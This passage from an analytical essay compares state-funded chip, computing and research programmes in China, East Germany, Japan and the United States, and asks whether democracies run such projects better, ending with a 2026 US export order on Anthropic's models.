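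Some of the investment turned out to be useful, though mostly to reunited Germany. *Made in GDR* (Park 2019) traces today's "Silicon Saxony", a cluster of hundreds of technology companies between Dresden and Chemnitz, to the Politburo's decision of 1986. Siemens and the American chipmaker AMD built plants in Dresden in the 1990s, partly because engineers trained by East Germany already lived there. Both companies also received large government subsidies, and the other East German chip centres, Erfurt and Frankfurt an der Oder, did much worse.

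### The chip plant that never opened

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or HSMC, began in 2017 with a promoter called Cao Shan, who promised a plant to rival SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Jane Zhang, who covered the story for the South China Morning Post, writes that Wuhan's government quickly joined in. The plan was worth 128 billion yuan, or about $18.5 billion.

HSMC looked convincing for a while. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as chief executive. In 2019 it obtained a deep-ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML, which Chinese chipmakers were struggling to buy even when they had the money. ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist*, which treats the whole company as a scam, describes a welcoming ceremony for the machine, held under a banner that said HSMC served the nation. The company soon pledged the machine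 as security for a bank loan.

On 30 July 2020 officials in Wuhan's Dongxihu district announced that the project could not continue because of a funding gap. The district took over the company that November, and Chiang left. He told Patterson (2020), in *China TSMC Rival HSMC Runs Out of Cash, Ex-CEO Says*, that the investors had run short of cash and that he "got caught by surprise". When Zhang visited the following March, the site was empty and silent.

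Peng writes in *Have HSMC's hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that 128 billion yuan had vanished, but that was the planned budget. The district reportedly put actual investment at about 15 billion yuan by the end of 2019, roughly an eighth of the plan. That is still an enormous loss for a city district. A veteran investor quoted in KrASIA's *Out of bargaining chips* said that local governments that discover fraud absorb the losses and stop talking about it. Their silence makes it easier for promoters to deceive other cities.

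HSMC is nevertheless a poor example of a soft budget constraint. The district was too small to pay for the rest of the project, and Beijing did not step in to build the plant. The project failed within about three years, as Maskin and Xu would expect when no single funder can afford both stages. China lost money and some of its engineers' time, but SMIC carried on.

### The chip fund and Tsinghua Unigroup

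Tsinghua Unigroup defaulted on a bond in the same week that the district's takeover of HSMC became public (Fortune, 2020). Under its chairman, Zhao Weiguo, Unigroup, which was affiliated with Tsinghua University, had entered the chip industry by buying companies with borrowed money. By mid-2020 it owed about 200 billion yuan. After the default, it went through a bankruptcy restructuring and changed owners.

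In May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve for embezzlement, steering profits to friends and relatives, and harming a listed company. Such sentences normally become life imprisonment. *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (Cui, 2025) describes one scheme in which he arranged for an associate's company to buy properties at a low price. Caixin (2025) puts the losses to state-owned and listed companies at over 1.4 billion yuan.

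That is less than 1 per cent of what Unigroup owed. The two figures measure different things, because much of the borrowed money bought factories and companies that still exist, but theft was not the main reason for the default. Banks and bondholders lent Unigroup far more than its business justified, very likely because they thought the state would never let a national champion fail.

Zhao came under investigation in 2022. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) describes this as part of a crackdown centred on the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The government created the fund in 2014, and its first round invested 138.7 billion yuan. According to TechNode (2022), 67 per cent went to chip manufacturing and 17 per cent to design.

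One company, Sino IC Capital, managed all of this money, so a few people could decide which chipmakers received billions. That made these people obvious targets for bribes. In July 2022 the Party's anti-corruption body began investigating Lu Jun, a former executive of the management company, and Ding Wenwu, the fund's head. Investigations of six more senior figures followed, according to TechNode (2023). The Party later expelled Lu for taking bribes.

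The authorities released few details, so outsiders cannot tell how many investments the bribery influenced. The South China Morning Post compared the scandal to the Hanxin affair of 2006, when a celebrated Chinese chip turned out to be a fake. The two scandals were similarly embarrassing, but nobody has shown that the Big Fund's main investments were fakes, and some of those companies now make advanced chips.

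The arrests don't seem to have frightened the remaining managers into doing nothing. In early 2023 the fund reportedly put 12.9 billion yuan into YMTC, a memory chip maker that had belonged to Unigroup. In 2024 the government launched a third round of 344 billion yuan, roughly as much as the first two rounds combined. Fortune (2024) called this "doubling down" after earlier efforts with mixed results.

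### Data centres without customers

The same kind of waste has occurred more recently in compute, which is closer to frontier AI. After ChatGPT appeared, officials and investors expected a boom in renting out AI processors. TechRadar reports that Chinese developers announced more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. It also repeats a claim from local publications, cited by MIT Technology Review, that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* gives another estimate, that many centres ran at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity in mid-2025.

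These are rough figures, and the 80 per cent is an upper limit. But most of a data centre's costs stay the same whether anyone uses it or not, so at 25 per cent of capacity each useful hour costs nearly four times as much as at full capacity. AI processors also become outdated within a few years, so unlike a railway that opens five years before it is needed, a processor that stands idle for two years may lose much of its value.

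Some of the waste came from building data centres in the wrong places or at the wrong size. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, said in The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) that some government-backed centres stood idle because they were far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Small, scattered centres are little use for training large models, which helps explain how China could have idle data centres in 2025 and laboratories badly short of compute in 2026.

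Soft budgets cannot be the whole explanation, because private operators who bought processors to rent out made the same mistake and were also struggling to survive. But those operators have to sell their equipment or close when the money runs out, while a city may keep an idle centre open for years because closing it would mean admitting the mistake. Caixin's *For China’s Local Governments, AI Won’t Replace Real Estate* (2026), a commentary published in September, argues that local governments are using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres in the hope of replacing their lost property income. It calls the expected returns "a mirage".

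According to Malay Mail (2025), China's economic planning agency (NDRC) reviewed data centres across the country and barred local governments from small computing projects. New centres would need an agreement with a buyer and a minimum rate of use. In Maskin and Xu's model, these rules are an attempt to screen out bad projects before the first payment. Qian and Xu would expect them to block a few good ones too.

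Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports, however, that Beijing has endorsed building moderately ahead of demand. An essay in Sixth Tone defends some of the excess, arguing that idle centres could later serve other industries, such as cloud computing and video games, if their owners keep them. Demand has since grown, which supports this argument for centres with good chips and fast connections, but only slightly for small, remote ones.

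### What the money also bought

In 2023 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro phone and found a processor that SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process. Many people in Washington had thought SMIC could not do this without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. SMIC had instead used older deep-ultraviolet machines and passed each wafer through them more often, which is slower and ruins more chips. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for its most advanced processes, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's.

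SMIC has succeeded in making advanced chips, but they are expensive, though far less so than East Germany's were. Subsidies may also let SMIC sell them for less than it spends. The shortage of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 shows that making a few advanced chips is much easier than making enough of them. American limits on equipment are a large part of the reason for the shortage.

YMTC did even better. In late 2022, TechInsights found its memory chips with 232 layers of storage cells in a product on general sale, which put the company roughly level with the world's leading memory-chip makers. Washington restricted exports to YMTC that December. YMTC was founded under Unigroup in 2016, so the reckless borrowing that ended in Unigroup's default also paid for one of China's best chipmakers. YMTC changed owners in Unigroup's bankruptcy, but its factories stayed open.

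The Big Fund's contribution to this success is harder to judge. SMIC was founded in 2000, 14 years before the fund, and both SMIC and YMTC relied heavily on foreign equipment. American restrictions and Beijing's orders to use domestic chips also sent them customers who would otherwise have bought abroad. Without the subsidies, SMIC would probably have survived in some form, but YMTC might not have, because it needed billions before it could sell anything.

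### Are the failures worth it?

Defenders of Chinese industrial policy accept failures like HSMC as necessary to produce successes like YMTC. They argue that a state, like a venture capitalist, can expect most companies to fail and a few to cover the losses. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Foundry HSMC Runs Out of Money Claims Ex-CEO* describes this approach of funding dozens of companies to see which survive, but suggests that it probably doesn't suit chips. Chipmakers improve step by step, and newcomers cannot skip steps. Each attempt also needs a very expensive plant and experienced engineers, and more money cannot quickly increase the number of such engineers.

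Whether the approach pays off depends on how quickly the state closes the companies that fail. Suppose it backs 20 companies, and each needs 3 billion yuan to show what it can do and another 7 billion to finish. Two succeed and are worth 80 billion yuan each to the country. If the state funds all 20 to the end, it spends 200 billion to gain 160 billion. If it closes all 18 failures after the first stage, it spends 74 billion. It gains more than it spends if it closes at least six of the 18 early. The same arithmetic applies to a private fund, but its investors would force it to stop funding failures.

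By this standard, China's record is mixed but better than East Germany's. HSMC closed early. Unigroup borrowed for years before its creditors lost patience, but the restructuring saved the valuable parts. Local governments seem slowest to close data centres, where each failure is smaller and easier to hide. East Germany backed one programme, and its main supporter also decided whether it had failed.

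The comparison also suggests that waste can stop a programme when it uses up resources the state cannot easily replace. Wasted money alone is unlikely to end the chip effort in a country of China's size, but skilled chip engineers and imported processors are harder to replace. A fraudulent plant that employs hundreds of engineers for three years therefore does more damage than its financial cost suggests.

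To test whether the successes justify the failures, researchers would need to know how much every level of government spent on each company, including those that closed. The total would have to include cheap loans, land and tax relief, since the Big Fund's investments are only part of the support. Researchers would also need to know how many working chips each plant makes, what each chip costs, and how many go to customers who were free to buy elsewhere. Finally, they would need to know how much was spent on each project after officials could see it was failing, because a stricter funder would have saved that money.

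Even complete accounts would not show what would have happened without the subsidies. The best available approach would be to compare, over several years, companies that just qualified for support with similar ones that just missed it. Listed companies such as SMIC publish some of the spending data in their accounts. Yields and unit costs are much harder to get, and since 2022 Chinese chipmakers have had good reason to keep them secret, because the figures would show Washington where its export controls are working.

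## Whether democracies do any better

Most of the cases so far come from dictatorships and one-party states, so they cannot show whether elected governments would have wasted less. Failures under authoritarian governments are weak evidence that authoritarian politics is to blame unless democracies fail less often or recover faster.

Hymans's list of nuclear projects is weak evidence that democracies do better. All six countries on it without authoritarian governments built the bomb, compared with four of the ten authoritarian countries whose efforts had ended. But five of the six began before 1970, and every project begun before then succeeded. The sixth, South Africa, was a democracy only for its white minority. Computing offers a better comparison, because elected governments have run large programmes with goals close to those of modern AI.

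### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build what it called Fifth Generation computers. They would use logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. A typical workstation of the time could make about 100,000 such inferences a second. The project aimed for between 100 million and a billion, by having many processors work on a problem at once.

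Japan's Fifth Generation computer project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers (Ishikawa, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, 1993). In a typical year, it spent less than 1 per cent of what the country's electronics industry spent on research, so the industry could easily survive its failure.

Researchers built parallel machines with about 1,000 processors. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) describes a theorem-proving program that ran faster almost in proportion to the number of processors and later solved some open problems in algebra. But the main programs ran only on the project's special machines. A committee that MITI set up praised the research but concluded that it was too far from the market's needs for companies to sell products based on it within a few years. This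 criticism is more credible because the committee was inclined to defend the project. By June 1992 the government was offering the software free to anyone, according to a New York Times article that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

Foreign computer scientists who evaluated the project disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong and, if so, what. Warren argues in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that MITI ran basic research like industrial development, fixing milestones and machines in advance, which left little room to change direction. According to the project's own *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, planners worked out the details of each of its three stages only at the end of the previous one. Both accounts may be right, since planners could revise a stage without questioning the decision to build special machines for logic programming.

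Shapiro (1992) thinks the researchers met their technical goals but never showed that logic programming was better than the alternatives, partly because they wrote applications themselves instead of leaving this to people who needed them. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992) calls the project a major success. He points out that MITI had no real alternative when it chose logic, because neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, were still at least seven years away.

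Treleaven's argument defends the original choice better than the decision to stick to it. In this case a democracy was slower to correct its mistake than a one-party state. MITI was still paying for its machine in 1992, while China's 863 programme, which had much less to lose, gave up on a Japanese-style machine around 1990.

MITI let the project run for its full ten years and added an eleventh, then scaled it down quickly. According to Uchida's figures, the annual budget fell from 7.2 billion yen in the 1991 financial year to 1.3 billion in 1993, and the number of outside company staff working on it fell from 500 to 50. A two-year follow-on project adapted the software to ordinary machines. About 30 researchers moved to universities, so some of the project's expertise survived.

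### Strategic Computing

The Japanese project alarmed American officials. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on everything from chips to AI software. DARPA planned to show its progress with a self-driving vehicle for the army, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

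The vehicle followed a road near Denver at walking pace in 1985, but shadows and mud could confuse it. In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office. He thought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were little more than clever programming, and he sharply cut AI spending. DARPA shifted to fast parallel computers, and the initiative had faded away by 1993.

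Strategic Computing missed its central goal of machine intelligence as clearly as the Japanese project did, and it cost more than twice as much. But it helped produce a scheduling program that the armed forces used to move troops and equipment to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, and it funded university research on speech recognition and self-driving cars.

DARPA changed course after about four years, much sooner than MITI. One reason is that it replaces its managers often, and a new manager has no need to defend his predecessor's choices. But new managers can also end promising work, as Glushko did with the N1 rocket.

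### The Super Collider

In October 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in an 87-kilometre ring beneath Texas. The project had already cost about $2 billion, and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The estimated total had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion.

Many members of Congress wanted to reduce the deficit, and the collider was competing with other expensive projects. In June 1993 the House of Representatives saved the planned space station by one vote, then voted heavily against the collider the next day.

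About $9 billion was still to be spent on the collider, so under Maskin and Dewatripont's model of soft budgets, finishing it made sense only if its results were worth more than that. Congress refused the next payment, something East Germany's leaders never did with their chip programme. Whether Congress was right depends on how much one values discoveries in physics. In 2012 physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, found the Higgs boson with a smaller machine, but they would probably have found it several years earlier with the American collider.

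The United States lost its lead in high-energy collisions in 2009, when CERN's Large Hadron Collider overtook the older American Tevatron, and has not regained it. If a dictator rather than Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, with the same result, we would say politics had derailed the programme.

### Why ARPANET worked

ARPANET, which connected its first four sites in 1969, is the American project usually compared with OGAS, the Soviet plan to manage the economy by computer. ARPANET's aim was much narrower. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, was paying for expensive computers at universities and laboratories, and Robert Taylor, who ran its small computing office, wanted researchers to be able to share them. In 1966 the agency's director gave him about $1 million to start, without asking Congress or any other department.

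Each site kept its own computer. A contractor placed a small standard machine beside it to handle the network traffic, so the site's programmers only had to connect their computer to that machine. ARPA could add a new site without redesigning the others.

Many researchers did not want outsiders using their computers. ARPA could insist on sharing because it paid for the machines, and it reportedly told the researchers not to expect new ones until they made full use of the network. Soviet ministries faced no such penalty for refusing to cooperate. ARPANET therefore succeeded partly because one funder had power over everyone involved, as Beria's committee did in the Soviet bomb project.

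A fairer comparison for ARPANET than OGAS is the small civilian network that the Soviet Union could have built but didn't. American officials never tried to run a whole economy by computer, and ARPANET did not have to take decisions away from officials or make factory managers report honestly. Few people would have noticed if it had failed.

Other democracies had trouble with networks too. In Britain, Donald Davies of the National Physical Laboratory worked out packet switching, which cuts messages into short blocks that can travel separately. ARPANET adopted this method. Davies proposed a national network in 1965, but the Post Office, which controlled the telephone lines, did not take it up, and he had to settle for one inside his laboratory. The Times Higher Education reviewer of Peters's book on OGAS warns Western readers not to be smug, because American and European commercial networks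 were a tangle of proprietary systems until the 1980s.

### What comparisons between countries find

Any single project may be unusual, so researchers have also compared large numbers of countries. Many start from the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that knowledge grows when people are free to criticise each other's ideas. Gao, Zang and colleagues tested this in *Does democracy cause innovation?* (2017). They compared how patenting changed in countries that became democratic with how it changed elsewhere over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.

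Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, used a different statistical method and added trademarks. Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, looked for indirect effects. In 2015, the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen studied economic growth instead of counting patents.

| Study | Countries and years | Measure of innovation | Effect of democracy |
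|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156 countries, 1964–2010 | Number of patents, citations to them and their originality | No direct positive effect |
| Wang and colleagues | 132 countries, 1980–2017 | Patent and trademark applications | Positive, as Yoon and colleagues report it |
| Yoon and colleagues | 121 countries, 2000–2010 | Patents granted in the United States | Small positive effect through freer information |
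| Knutsen | Worldwide, with some data from the early 19th century | Economic growth due to technology | Positive |

Yoon and colleagues rated democracy on a scale from −10 to 10 and used a press-freedom index to measure how freely information circulates. Their estimate implies that a country moving from −6 to 6 would produce about 5.9 per cent more patents because information circulates more freely. The evidence for this effect is weak, because its p-value in the main test was 0.078, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

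But when they separated direct from indirect effects, they found that democracy's direct effect on patents was negative, and that freer information and markets together offset only about 16 per cent of it. Overall, they estimate that the natural logarithm of patents falls by 0.029 for each point of democracy. For the same 12-point move, that means about 29 per cent fewer patents (e^(−0.348) ≈ 0.71), but this estimate is also too uncertain to rule out no effect.

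The study is also of limited use for comparing China and the United States, because it measures how patents changed within each country as its democracy score changed. China's score stayed at −7 and the United States' at 10 for the whole period, so neither country adds information about the effect of becoming more or less democratic. The method measures effects only two years ahead, while institutions may take decades to affect research.

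Knutsen's data cover a much longer period. He argues that dictators restrict civil liberties and the flow of information to stay in power, even when this makes them poorer, and that the restrictions slow technological change. But economists attribute to technology whatever growth remains after they account for labour and capital, so this measure can also reflect better management. It also includes how well a country uses technology, as well as how much it invents.

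In *Political systems affect innovation*, Commander, Estrin and De Silva (2022) also associate democracy with more innovation overall, but add that different political systems produce different kinds of innovation. An average across all patents could therefore hide an advantage in one field and a disadvantage in another.

Patents are a particularly poor measure of state programmes. Governments keep weapons research secret, and American patents mostly cover inventions whose owners want to sell in the United States. Chinese local governments have subsidised patent applications, which encourages companies to file weak ones. Patent counts also miss methods that companies publish without patenting, as DeepSeek has done. Failed projects can also produce many patents. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which failed, produced 382, according to Tokyo Weekender.

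Together, the studies don't support a large and rapid effect of democracy on invention. They are compatible with a slower effect like the one Knutsen finds, but none can show whether a democracy would have run a particular programme better.

### Washington's order to Anthropic

For years American export controls covered the chips and tools used for AI but not the models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The Straits Times explained that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time.

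Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the partner that reported it.

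The government began to retreat on 26 June, when it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos. It withdrew the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on future releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. In early July Mythos was still open only to selected American organisations. That may have been partly Anthropic's choice, since the company had restricted access to the model from the start.

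The US government also asked OpenAI to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6, and the company offered the model to a small group of vetted partners instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist, which was due to take effect later in the year, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

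In this case the US government acted more abruptly than the Chinese government did with its own export controls on AI. The Chinese ministries published a draft, allowed a month for comment and exempted online use of restricted models, whereas the American order cut off online use the same day. Competitive elections did not prevent a sudden political decision, and Gold reports that the episode showed that the United States lacked a consistent regulatory framework.

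The disruption lasted less than three weeks, which is short compared with China's lag of roughly half a year. Anthropic could also publish its objections within hours and say the government had acted unfairly. Chinese companies seldom challenge Beijing like this, so outsiders often learn of its instructions months later from unnamed sources. We don't know how much research Anthropic lost while its foreign employees could not use the models.

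### What may really differ

Elected governments also choose the wrong machines, abandon half-built projects and interfere with companies without warning. Any advantage they have probably comes from how many people can support, criticise, leave or stop a project without the ruler's permission.

Independent funders can keep an unpopular idea alive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, moved from Pittsburgh to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on American military money. A Canadian research institute supported him when many experts thought neural networks unpromising. In 2012 he and two students built a program that recognised images far better than rival programs did, which helped start the current boom in AI.

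Having more funders also means that more bad projects get funded. Suppose each funder accepts a good but unusual idea with a probability of 0.2 and a bad one with a probability of 0.1. With five funders who decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, for the good idea and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, for the bad one. A country with many funders therefore has a greater need to find and close failing projects.

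Open criticism helps expose failing projects. *Playing the long game*, in The Loop, argues that advisers to autocrats may be afraid to voice controversial ideas. Gerhard Schürer's warnings about East German chips stayed inside the leadership, while anyone could read that Japan's Fifth Generation project had missed its goals. But the criticism did not make MITI stop the project early. The Chinese government also accepted public criticism of its draft rules on generative AI in 2023, when it wanted the technology badly enough.

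Democracies usually let scientists leave a project or the country, but not always. In 1950 the American authorities accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies, revoked his security clearance and then kept him in the country for five years. After he went to China in 1955, he led its missile programme. The United States could do without him because it had many other rocket engineers and continued to attract foreigners. Freedom to leave also makes recruitment easier, since a foreign researcher risks less by joining a laboratory that cannot keep him there.

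Democracies and authoritarian states differ less than one might expect in their ability to end failed projects. Britain and France kept paying for Concorde, their supersonic airliner, as its costs rose several times over, partly because their 1962 treaty gave neither government a way out. China cancelled its first astronaut project, and the Soviet leadership eventually cancelled its Moon rocket. But a dictator's favourite project may continue until he changes his mind or loses power, whereas Congress cancelled the Super Collider even though President Clinton wanted to keep it. Fixed end dates can also help, and any government can set them. Japan set one for the Fifth Generation project, and the Soviet Union gave its START team three years.
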